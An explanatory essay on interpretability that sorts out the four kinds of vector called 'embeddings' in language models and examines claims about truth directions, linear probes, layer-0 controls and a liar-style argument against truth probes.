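# What "embedding space" means in claims about truth directions in language models

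## The four kinds of vector called "embeddings"

A large language model processes text by turning it into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, and doing arithmetic on them. Over the past few years, several research groups have reported that in some models the vectors for true statements are separate from the vectors for false ones. They call the axis from the false group to the true group a truth direction. AI safety researchers are interested because a reliable truth direction would let them check a model's output without relying on its self-reports.

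Stated more loosely, the claim is that language models have a "truth dimension" in their "embedding space". Jansma's sceptical online essay *Truth is not a direction* describes the idea roughly as models encoding texts as vectors in "some embedding space", where one direction might correspond to truth. But people use "embedding" for at least four sets of vectors, which are produced in different ways and can hold different information. Nobody can check the claim until someone says which vectors they measured.

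The easiest way to tell the four apart is to follow one sentence through a model and see where each turns up.

### One sentence through a language model

The example in this section is "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", a false statement that Marks and Tegmark used in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) when they looked for truth directions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The sizes below are for LLaMA-2-13B, the 13-billion-parameter model in that family. It is a decoder-only transformer, which reads a text from left to right and, at each point, computes scores for what might come next. It has 40 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 entries, according to its configuration file on the model-hosting site Hugging Face (*Llama-2-13b-hf / config.json*).

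A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay the same for every text it processes. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the input text each time it processes one.

**Text to tokens.** A tokenizer cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses byte-pair encoding, which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together. If each word of the Chicago sentence takes one token and the full stop takes another, the sentence has eight tokens, not counting a start-of-text marker. At this stage a token is only an index into the vocabulary. We write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$.

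**Tokens to vectors.** The model looks up each token in the input embedding matrix $E$, a learned table with 32,000 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 164 million numbers. The row for a token is its token embedding. The row for "Canada" is the same in a true sentence, a false sentence and a recipe. As Lee, Weber and colleagues explain in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), these rows form the model's initial hidden states:

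$$h_i^{(0)} = E[t_i]$$

The superscript is the layer number, so $h_i^{(0)}$ is the vector at position $i$ at "layer 0", before any transformer layer has acted. Some models also encode word order at layer 0. The original transformer, for example, adds a position vector to each token embedding at the bottom of the network, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). The LLaMA models instead encode position inside every layer, by rotating some of the vectors that the layer uses (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, *LLaMA*, 2023). Layer 0 of LLaMA-2-13B therefore holds only token embeddings.

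**Forty rounds of addition.** Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already at that position. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, write this out in two lines. With the numbering used here, layer $\ell$ computes

$$a_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

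$$h_i^{(\ell)} = a_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(a_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, and adds in a mixture of vectors derived from those positions according to the weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. In this model it expands the 5,120 numbers to 13,824, applies a non-linear function and comes back down to 5,120. (Both parts first rescale their input to a standard size, which the equations leave out.)

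*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each position the residual stream. After layer 40, the vector over the full stop is the full stop's token embedding plus 40 attention outputs and 40 MLP outputs. The vector at one position after a given layer is a residual-stream activation. With eight positions and 41 levels, counting layer 0, this short sentence has 328 of them.

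Attention covers only the current and earlier positions, so the activation over "Chicago" is the same whether the sentence ends in "Canada" or "Illinois". An activation can depend on the whole statement only at the final word and the full stop, which is why Marks and Tegmark took the vectors for their visualisations from the full stop. In LLaMA-2-13B they used layer 15.

**Vectors to word scores.** After the last layer the model normalises the vector once more: it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $U$, which also has one row of 5,120 numbers for each of the 32,000 tokens. (In this model $U$ is a separate matrix from $E$, though some models use a single matrix for both jobs.)

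$$z_i = U \cdot \mathrm{norm}\big(h_i^{(40)}\big)$$

The result $z_i$ contains 32,000 scores, called logits, one for each token that could come next. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(v) = \frac{e^{z_{i,v}}}{\sum_w e^{z_{i,w}}}$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's gets about 7.4 times its probability, since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

The scores at the full stop are for the next token, which might start a new sentence about anything. None of these steps outputs a verdict on whether the sentence about Chicago is true. To get one, Marks and Tegmark put two labelled examples before the sentence and the words "This statement is:" after it, then compared the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE".

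In Meta's code for Llama 2, the forward pass takes only a few lines, which look up the tokens in a table named `tok_embeddings`, loop over the layers, apply the final normalisation and multiply by a matrix named `output`. In those lines, the word "embeddings" refers only to the lookup table at the model's input.

### One vector for a whole text

A text-embedding model returns one vector for a whole text, such as the sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada." A search engine, for instance, can compare that vector with the vectors of other texts. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

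The embedding model is usually a transformer too, with its own token table and layers. It has an extra step at the end, which reduces the final vectors, one per token, to a single vector. Common methods are to average the vectors over all positions or to keep only the one at a chosen position. Many models then scale the result to length 1. A user who calls the model through a company's programming interface (API) sends text and receives the finished vector, while the vectors used to build it stay on the company's servers.

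That gives four objects:

| Object | Weights or activations? | One vector for each… | Does it depend on context? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding matrix $E$ | Weights | token in the vocabulary | No | Anyone who has the weights |
| Residual-stream activations | Activations | token position, at each layer | Yes, from layer 1 on: the token and the text before it | Anyone who can run the weights and record the intermediate steps |
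| Unembedding matrix $U$ | Weights | token in the vocabulary | No | Anyone who has the weights |
| Text embedding | Activations, reduced to one output | whole text | Yes: the whole text | Anyone who can run the embedding model or call its API |

LLaMA-2-13B's weights are public, so outside researchers can study $E$, $U$ and the activations directly. When a company keeps a chat model's weights private, they usually can't access any of the three. They can often get text embeddings from another model the company sells, but that model has different weights and a different training objective, so its embeddings don't show the chat model's $E$, $U$ or activations.

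$E$, $U$ and the activations are also easy to confuse because, in LLaMA-2-13B, all three consist of vectors with 5,120 entries. We can therefore compute the dot product of a direction found among layer-15 activations with the row of $E$ for "Canada", but the result may not mean the same thing as the direction's dot product with a layer-15 activation. If a text embedding has a different number of entries, we can't compute its dot product with the direction.

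### Directions and probes

A direction in a space of vectors is itself a vector, say $\theta$. A vector's score along $\theta$ is the dot product of the two, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A linear probe is a classifier that labels a statement true if its vector's score is above some threshold and false if it is below.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a model's activations had two entries instead of 5,120. Two true statements give $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and two false ones give $(1, -3)$ and $(-3, 1)$. The first entry does not sort them, since one of the true statements has $-1$ there and one of the false ones has $1$. The second entry fails in the same way. But take the average of the true vectors, $(1, 1)$, and subtract the average of the false ones, $(-1, -1)$. The difference is $\theta = (2, 2)$, and the dot products are

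- $(3, -1) \cdot (2, 2) = 6 - 2 = 4$ and $(-1, 3) \cdot (2, 2) = -2 + 6 = 4$ for the true statements;
- $(1, -3) \cdot (2, 2) = 2 - 6 = -4$ and $(-3, 1) \cdot (2, 2) = -6 + 2 = -4$ for the false ones.

With a threshold of 0, the probe gets all four right. Subtracting the mean of the false vectors from the mean of the true ones is the core of what Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. They pass the score through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ to get a number between 0 and 1, so a score of 4 becomes about 0.98 and a score of $-4$ about 0.02. Other methods, such as logistic regression, adjust $\theta$ until the predictions fit the labels, and can produce a different direction from the same data.

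The example also shows why "truth dimension" is a poor name. It suggests that one of the 5,120 entries measures truth, whereas a direction can involve all of them. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual entries of the residual stream have no special status, because if you rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before.

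A truth direction is a direction along which a model's vectors for true statements separate from its vectors for false ones. A claim to have found one should specify the model, the set of vectors (with the layer and position, if they are activations) and the statements. The direction also needs to be tested on statements that weren't used to find it. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, comparisons of the type "x is larger than y", has 1,980 statements, far fewer than the vectors' 5,120 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction and threshold will almost always split them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Marks and Tegmark therefore scored their probes on held-out statements and on datasets with other topics and sentence structures.

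### What counts as "true"

The main studies use "truth" in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark mean the factual correctness of simple, uncontroversial declarative statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which is false. They leave out the correctness of answers to questions, insincere expressions of opinion, and cases where a model writes something false because it was instructed to. Yu and colleagues also restrict themselves to simple, unambiguous statements that can be labeled true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, add content that is neither true nor false, and train their probe to separate true statements from everything else. This report uses "true" in the narrow factual sense from here on.

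Even within that scope, the label is ambiguous. Nearly everyone who knows where Chicago is agrees it is not in Canada, so a direction that sorts such statements correctly might track what is true or what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two.

### Testing whether the model uses a direction

A probe can score well on information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the model's output. To test whether the information has an effect, researchers change the activations during a run and check how the output changes.

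In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on an altered version of a text, for example one where replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes a false statement true. The researcher saves the activation at one position and layer, then runs the model on the original text and replaces the matching activation with the saved one. If this raises the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE", the activation at that position and layer carries something that affects the model's answer.

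Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. It replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha\theta$, where $\alpha$ is a number the researcher chooses, and the remaining layers compute from the altered vector. In the two-number example with $\alpha = 1$, a false statement's vector $(1, -3)$ becomes $(3, -1)$, the vector of a true statement. The researcher then checks whether the model's answer also changes.

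## How writers on truth directions use the word "embedding"

In mathematics, an embedding is a mapping that places one structure inside another. Language researchers borrowed the word for placing words in a vector space, and then used it for the vectors themselves. They kept the name as new models produced new kinds of vector, so papers on truth directions now use "embedding" for several objects, sometimes for two in one paragraph.

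### From word vectors to sentence vectors

Accounts of modern word embeddings usually start in 2013 with word2vec, a method from Google. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) trained small networks to predict either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. Training gives each word in the vocabulary one vector, which stays the same in every sentence. They called these vectors "word vectors". *On word embeddings*, an online history of the subject, lists that term as interchangeable with "word embeddings".

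These vectors became famous for their arithmetic. If you take the vector for "Paris", subtract the one for "France" and add the one for "Italy", the nearest word is "Rome". The test questions included pairs of American cities and states, such as Chicago and Illinois. The best model got 65.6% of all 19,544 questions exactly right. In their conclusion, Mikolov and colleagues mention ongoing work that used word vectors "for verification of correctness of existing facts".

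Checking facts with embeddings is an older idea than truth directions, and a different one. The obvious way to do it with word arithmetic is to compare the vector difference between "Chicago" and "Canada" with the differences between other cities and their countries. This only compares words. Word2vec has no vector for the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", so the statement can't be placed on the true or false side of a direction.

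Skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours, learns two vectors per word, one for the word as input and one for the word as a prediction. These are rough precursors of the rows of $E$ and $U$. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) calls the input vector the "word embedding" and the output vector the "context embedding". The second name is misleading, because the vector is a fixed entry in a table and does not depend on context.

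In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) noted that fixed word vectors are limited by "their indifference to word order" and that you can't easily get the meaning of "Air Canada" by combining "Air" and "Canada". In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) instead computed each word's vector from the whole sentence. They named the result ELMo, for "Embeddings from Language Models", which extended the word "embedding" from vectors stored in a lookup table to vectors that a network computes separately for each text.

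ELMo uses a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. For the word at position $k$ it produces a context-free vector $h_{k,0}$ and two context-dependent ones, $h_{k,1}$ and $h_{k,2}$, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k = \gamma \sum_{j=0}^{2} s_j\, h_{k,j}$$

The weights $s_j$ add up to 1, and each task has its own learned weights and scale $\gamma$. An ELMo embedding can therefore mix layer 0 with later layers. It also depends on the words that come after the token, unlike an activation in LLaMA-2-13B.

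BERT, a transformer that Google released later in 2018, also reads in both directions, and "contextual embedding" became a common name for the vectors inside such models. By then, researchers were also using "embedding" for vectors that represent whole sentences. Dies and colleagues cite a 2018 paper subtitled *Probing sentence embeddings for linguistic properties*.

### Current uses

Some writers now reserve "embedding" for the input table. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) calls a vector an embedding only until it has passed through the first layer, after which vectors are "no longer considered embeddings" and become "latents". Guha uses "activations" only for the outputs of individual components inside a layer, such as the query vectors that attention uses. What this report calls a residual-stream activation is therefore a latent in Guha's terms.

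Guha measures the angles between token embeddings in dozens of models and uses them to estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions the later vectors have room for. This assumes that token embeddings are a guide to later vectors, and Guha's strict vocabulary makes the assumption easy to spot. Guha calls it a hypothesis and proposes measuring the later vectors to test it.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses "embedding space" differently, to mean "the space of vocabulary items", which has one coordinate per vocabulary entry. The paper maps a model's internal vectors into this space by multiplying them by the embedding matrix. For LLaMA-2-13B, a vector in this space would have 32,000 entries instead of 5,120. Each coordinate is the score for one token, so one of them would be the score for "true". That score measures how strongly a vector is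 associated with the word, and the vector for a false statement might be associated with it too, although someone could reasonably call the coordinate a truth dimension.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) uses "embedding" for the vector that a model computes from the whole context just before it scores possible next words. This vector's counterparts are the "unembedding" vectors, the rows of $U$.

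Writers on truth directions often use "embedding" to mean an activation. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) "extract a specific embedding from a designated hidden layer" and give it to a probe. Earlier in the same post, they list "the embeddings, parameters, and activations within an LLM" as if these were separate things.

Dies and colleagues write in their introduction, "we treat a statement's embedding as a belief state". According to their methods section, these embeddings are activations from one layer. For each model and dataset, they choose the layer that best separates true statements from the rest. Their main probe uses the activations at all of a statement's tokens, while some descriptive comparisons use only the final token's activation. So a "statement's embedding" is a sequence of vectors for the probe and a single vector for those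 comparisons, and neither comes from a text-embedding model. A developer who knows embeddings as what an API returns could easily conclude from the introduction alone that the experiment studied those.

### A worked case: *Truth is not a direction*

Jansma, a scientist who works on emergence and information theory, published *Truth is not a direction* on 10 July 2026. It contains a small experiment and a logical argument, and the word "embedding" is a problem only in the experiment.

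Jansma built a truth probe for Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, from 120 sentences labelled true or false. Like Marks and Tegmark, Jansma took the difference between the two groups' "mean embeddings" as the direction, then used logistic regression to turn scores along it into probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classified 34 of 36 held-out sentences correctly (94%). Its AUC was 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one about 98% of the time. The errors were on arithmetic sentences such as "five times seven is thirty-five".

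If the 36 sentences were a random sample of similar sentences, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy would be wide, from about 82% to 98%. Jansma fairly calls this a toy example.

The bigger problem is that Jansma doesn't specify the layer, the token position or how each sentence became one vector. "Mean embeddings" refers to an average over sentences, and each sentence's vector may also be an average over tokens. The vectors are most likely residual-stream activations, since Jansma took the difference-in-means method from work on activations. But the description also fits a plain average of token embeddings from the input table, and a 94% score would mean something quite different in that case.

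The logical argument doesn't depend on any of this. Let $t(s)$ be the probe's label for a sentence $s$, either TRUE or FALSE, and let $L$ be the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." There are two cases:

- If $t(L)$ is TRUE, then what $L$ states is not the case, so $L$ is false and the label is wrong.
- If $t(L)$ is FALSE, then what $L$ states is the case, so $L$ is true and the label is wrong.

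Jansma concludes that no probe can capture truth exactly for a language that can describe the probe and its outputs. English is such a language, so no probe gets every English sentence right.

I think this is correct, but it is less paradoxical than Jansma makes it sound.

The classic liar sentence, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* entry, states that it is itself untrue, and nothing outside the sentence can settle whether it is true. $L$ is instead about the output of a program, which we can check by running it. If the program returns 0.3, for example, the label is FALSE, so $L$ is true and the probe is wrong. Jansma reports that the scores for such sentences were "all over the place", but whatever the score, $L$ has a definite truth value, opposite to the label. A contradiction arises only if we assume that the probe never errs.

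Jansma considers whether a more flexible probe could avoid the problem by letting truth come in degrees from 0 to 1. If "This sentence is not true" has degree $x$, it must also have degree $1 - x$, which works if $x = 1/2$. But the problem returns with "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". A score below 0.5 would make this sentence wholly true, with degree 1, and any other score would make it wholly false, with degree 0, so no score can match the sentence's degree of truth.

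Letting the probe also answer NEITHER works better, but only for some sentences. If it answers NEITHER to $L$, then $L$ is false, since the label wasn't FALSE, and the probe has abstained without making an error. The sentence "The probe does not label this sentence TRUE" is still a problem. The label TRUE would make it false, and any other label would make it true, so the probe must either mislabel it or miss a truth by abstaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a similar variant, with "not true" in place of "false", which is a problem even for people who deny that every sentence is true or false.

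The argument is more general than the title suggests and would apply to any neural network, whether or not it represents truth as a direction. Jansma notes that a non-linear classifier would fail in the same way. So would a probe on any layer, a probe on API embeddings, or a person who has to answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?"

The argument from $L$ also leaves the main empirical question open. A probe could label every sentence about cities and chemical elements correctly and still fail on $L$. Jansma accepts that truth probes can be useful, and argues against the bolder idea that a superhuman AI might encode the truth of every proposition in its geometry. One counterexample is enough to refute that idea. But for anyone who wants to know whether a model has misreported a fact, the errors on arithmetic matter more than the failure on $L$, because "five times seven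 is thirty-five" is an ordinary true sentence.

### Questions that identify the vectors

To find out what a claim about "embeddings" refers to, ask:

1. Are the vectors weights or activations?
2. Which model do they come from?
3. If they are activations, which layer?
4. Which token position?
5. Did the researchers pool several vectors into one, and how?

Even the geometry of the input embedding table varies by model. Guha found that in some models most pairs of token embeddings are almost perpendicular, while in others the average pair points in noticeably similar directions.

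People disagree about the best layer to probe. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers because they expected a model to evaluate truth only after processing grammar and word meaning. A commenter on their post argued for middle layers and reported that the best probe for Llama 3.3 70B was at layer 22 of 80.

The same commenter preferred to score every token and average the scores, since single scores are noisy. For a linear probe, averaging the raw scores is the same as pooling the vectors first:

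$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta \cdot h_i = \theta \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\Big)$$

Averaging the token vectors can weaken the signal. In the eight-token Chicago sentence, replacing "Canada" with "Illinois" changes only the last two vectors, so the average changes by a quarter of the mean change in those two.

Here are the answers to the questions for four of the works discussed so far. The entry for Marks and Tegmark covers their visualisations, and the layers listed for Levinstein and Herrmann are those of the probes they trained without labels.

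| Work | Model | Vectors | Layer | Token position | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | Activations | 15 | Full stop | None |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA 30b | Activations | Last, fourth-last and eighth-last | Last token | None |
| Dies and colleagues, main probe | Sixteen open models | Activations | Best-separating layer for each model and dataset | All tokens | The probe combines the token vectors |
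| Jansma | Qwen3.5-4B | "Embeddings", probably activations | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

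## What the input embedding matrix can say about truth

Statements can be true or false, but each row of the input embedding matrix $E$ represents a single token, such as "Canada", which is neither. To look for a truth direction at layer 0, a researcher needs one vector for the whole statement, obtained by taking the vector at one position or combining the vectors from all positions. A linear probe can't separate true from false statements using either kind of vector unless the statements' wording correlates with their truth.

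### The vector over the full stop

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama and Gemma models. Like Marks and Tegmark, they took their vectors from the full stop that ends every statement.

At layer 0, the vector at that position is

$$h_n^{(0)} = E[\text{"."}]$$

for every statement in the dataset. A probe that receives the same vector every time returns the same score every time, so it has to label all the statements true or all of them false. If half are true, its accuracy is 50%. More training data would not help, and neither would a more flexible probe.

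Models that add learned position vectors at layer 0, such as GPT-2, are an exception. In these models, the layer-0 vector for the final period is $E[\text{"."}] + P[n]$, where $P[n]$ is the vector for position $n$, so it encodes the statement's length in tokens. If the false statements in a dataset tend to be longer, perhaps because more of them contain "not", a probe can beat chance by using the length.

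Published layer-0 accuracies for truth probes are hard to find. The closest is in *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its probes separated coherent statements from contradictions, paradoxes and puzzles, using 85 prompts built from 17 philosophical cases. Coherence is a different label from truth, because "A square is drawn inside a circle" counts as coherent whether or not anyone has drawn one.

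Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.50 at the embedding output and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. Lee interprets this as evidence that the information is weak or absent at the input and grows with depth. But all the prompts used one template, and the probe used the vector at the position just before the model's answer, which almost certainly held the same token each time. If so, the probe's input at the embedding output was the same for every prompt, and it could only score 0.50.

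### Adding up the token embeddings

A linear probe can't separate true statements from false ones using the sum of all the token embeddings in each statement, even though that sum differs between "The city of Paris is in France." and "The city of Paris is in Japan."

Take any direction $\theta$. Let $p$, $k$, $f$ and $j$ be the dot products of $\theta$ with the embeddings of "Paris", "Tokyo", "France" and "Japan", and let $c$ be the total for the words that all the statements share. (If a name takes several tokens, use the total for its pieces.) The scores of four statements are then:

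| Statement | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | Yes | $c + p + f$ |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | Yes | $c + k + j$ |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | No | $c + p + j$ |
| The city of Tokyo is in France. | No | $c + k + f$ |

The two true scores add up to $2c + p + k + f + j$, and so do the two false scores. If some threshold $\tau$ had both true scores above it and both false scores at or below it, the true scores would add up to more than $2\tau$ and the false scores to at most $2\tau$. This is impossible because the totals are equal. Putting the true statements below the threshold fails for the same reason.

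For example, let $c = 0$, $p = f = 1$ and $k = j = -1$. The true statements score 2 and $-2$, and both false ones score 0, so no single threshold separates the true from the false. A threshold of 1 gets three of the four right, which is the most any linear probe can classify correctly here.

The usual training methods do worse than that. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the mean of the true vectors and the mean of the false ones as its direction, and here the two means are equal, so the difference is zero. Logistic regression also gives $\theta = 0$ and assigns every statement a probability of 0.5, because its loss is convex and the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is proportional to the difference between the two groups' sums, which is zero. The same happens in any dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements where each token appears equally often in both groups.

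Averaging the embeddings instead of adding them changes nothing. The average score of a statement is above $\tau$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\theta \cdot E[t_i] - \tau\big) > 0,$$

and the left-hand side is again a sum with one term per token, so the argument goes through as before. It also covers a linear probe that receives the token embeddings side by side, with separate weights for each position, as long as the names line up. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, prove a related result for a one-layer transformer without its normalisation step.

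A non-linear probe can separate the true statements from the false ones in the numerical example. Squaring the scores gives 4 for both true statements and 0 for both false ones, so a threshold of 2 now works. But it works only because the example gave Paris the same number as France, and Tokyo the same number as Japan. The embeddings encoded something like a region for each name, and squaring the scores compared the regions. If the rows had nothing in common, the probe would have to memorise which city goes with which country. In both cases, the probe itself would have to compute whether a statement is true, because nothing in the layer-0 vectors marks it as true.

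In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's datasets using only the text, represented as weighted counts of words, word pairs and short character strings. Garg trained one, a set of small decision trees, on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." and tested it on the same city-country pairs with "not" inserted, which reverses every label. It scored 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because pairs it had memorised as true were now false. A linear classifier, which cannot store pairs in this way, scored 47%.

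### Layer 0 as a control

The impossibility proof needs four statements that swap the same words, and real datasets don't always contain such sets. Suppose someone makes 100 true statements from a random sample of the world's cities, and 100 false ones by pairing the cities with countries drawn evenly from a list. "China" might end 15 of the true statements and only one of the false ones. A linear probe on summed token embeddings could then give "China" a high score and get 15 of those 16 statements right without any information about where the cities are.

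Some statements are even easier for a linear probe to classify. "Sixty-two is larger than fifty-eight." is true because the first number minus the second is positive, and that difference is a sum of separate contributions. The proof doesn't apply here because no four comparisons have the pattern it requires. If $a > b$ and $c > d$ were true while $a > d$ and $c > b$ were false, with no two numbers equal, we would have $a < d < c < b < a$, which is impossible. A classifier only needs features that identify which number comes second, and a word pair such as "than fifty" is enough.

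Garg found that wording alone predicted truth with 99% accuracy on the "larger than" statements and 97% on the "smaller than" ones, but only 46% on the city statements, with a confidence interval of 40% to 52%. Accuracy was 65% on Spanish–English translations and 62% on a collection of common claims, so their wording is slightly informative about truth. A truth probe's 99% accuracy on the number comparisons is therefore almost no evidence about the model's activations, though the same score on the city statements would be impressive.

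To put scores on a common scale, Garg subtracts the accuracy available from wording, called the floor, and divides by the room left above it:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on both kinds of number comparison and tested them on translations, where they were 97% accurate. The text-only classifier was 49% accurate on the same test, so $U = 0.48 / 0.51 \approx 0.94$. The wording that separates large numbers from small ones doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have learned something else.

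Training on "larger than" and testing on "smaller than" is a harder test, because the cue for truth is reversed. The text-only classifier got every statement wrong. The published probe for LLaMA-2-13B got only 7% right, which suggests that its direction mostly tracked whether the larger number came first. The probe for the 70B model got 55% right.

A layer-0 probe can serve as the same sort of control as a classifier trained on word counts. Unlike word counts, token embeddings place similar words close together, so the probe can extend a cue to words it hasn't seen, as a probe on later layers could. The control must pool all of a statement's tokens. A layer-0 probe that reads only the full stop scores 50% even when the wording reveals the label, while from layer 1 onwards attention can carry that cue into the full stop's position. In Lee's experiment, the useful controls were the classifiers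 given only the token count or the words, which scored between 0.49 and 0.54.

Researchers can also test directly what a later layer adds by using conditional probing, which Garg traces to a 2021 paper by Hewitt and colleagues. They train one probe on the embedding layer alone and another on the embedding layer joined to a later layer. The second probe's improvement over the first measures the information that the later layer adds. This method avoids penalising the later layer for dropping details about the original words.

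Passing these controls rules out word choice, but it doesn't establish that a direction tracks truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on city statements in Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were almost perfect from layer 4, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. A direction that tracks whether the named city is in the named country would behave this way. It would need more than token embeddings, and it would still treat "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

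### Similar words, and the words "true" and "false"

However, related words often have similar rows in $E$. Lee and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of some tokens in GPT-2's input matrix. For "police", they include "cops", "NYPD" and "LAPD", and for "Nissan", they include "Mazda", "Hyundai" and "Toyota". Guha found the strongest similarities between variants of one word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and weaker ones between related words, such as "cat" and "dog".

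Word arithmetic also works to some extent. Guha took the embedding of "king", subtracted "man", added "woman" and looked at the 40 nearest tokens, leaving out any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". Both "queen" and "girl" were on the list, though "queen" was not at the top.

Similarity between rows of the embedding matrix helps little in judging whether a statement is true. "France" and "Japan" are both names of countries, so their rows are probably similar, but swapping one for the other can turn a true statement into a false one.

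The matrix does have separate rows for "true" and "false", and their difference $d = E[\text{true}] - E[\text{false}]$ is a direction. Along it, "true" always scores higher than "false", by

$$d \cdot E[\text{true}] - d \cdot E[\text{false}] = \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

A direction can separate the embedding rows for "true" and "false", but the same holds for any two different rows, including those for "cat" and "dog". A statement can contain either "true" or "false" whatever its truth value. For example, "It is false that Paris is in Japan" is true, and its summed embedding includes the row for "false".

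### Places and dates in static word vectors

Unlike the truth of a statement, a city's location is a property of a named thing, so a fixed vector for the name can carry information about it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much information about location such vectors carry.

Gurnee and Tegmark decoded the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures from Llama-2 activations, and presented this as evidence that the model had more than "superficial statistics". Barenholtz repeated the analysis with fixed, or "static", word vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText, representing each name as the average of its words' vectors without processing it through a neural network.

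Barenholtz used data on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the original split into training and test items. The probe was ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Barenholtz scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Static vectors reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. Barenholtz also probed Llama-2-7B itself, including its own token embeddings. These are the results on the test items that GloVe covers:

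| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token of the name | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer chosen on validation data | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Llama-2's input matrix holds about as much linearly decodable information about places as the older word vectors, and the later layers hold much more. Even the last token of a name, often a fragment of a word, accounts for about half of the variation in latitude and longitude.

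This is less remarkable than it sounds. Garg predicted the same places' coordinates from the spelling of their names and got an $R^2$ of 0.61. Most of the variation is also between countries, so predicting the average coordinates of a place's true country gives 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, predictions from averaged layer-0 embeddings hardly correlate with the real positions (0.10 for latitude and 0.08 for longitude). Llama-2's later layers do better, at 0.35 and 0.23, but these correlations are still weak. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average.

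Part of the later layers' advantage comes from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this using static vectors trained on Wikipedia, with a separate vector for each article, so two towns with the same name have different vectors. On the items they covered, these vectors scored 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death. Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90 on the coordinates and 0.82 on year of death. The comparison favours the static vectors because they are already matched to the right article, while Llama-2-7B has to infer it from the name.

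Barenholtz concludes that decoding a property from a model's activations does not by itself show that the model has built a representation of the world. Researchers should also report results for static vectors, and say how large the model's advantage over them is and what it consists of. This comparison can't show whether the model uses the information; testing that requires an intervention such as steering.

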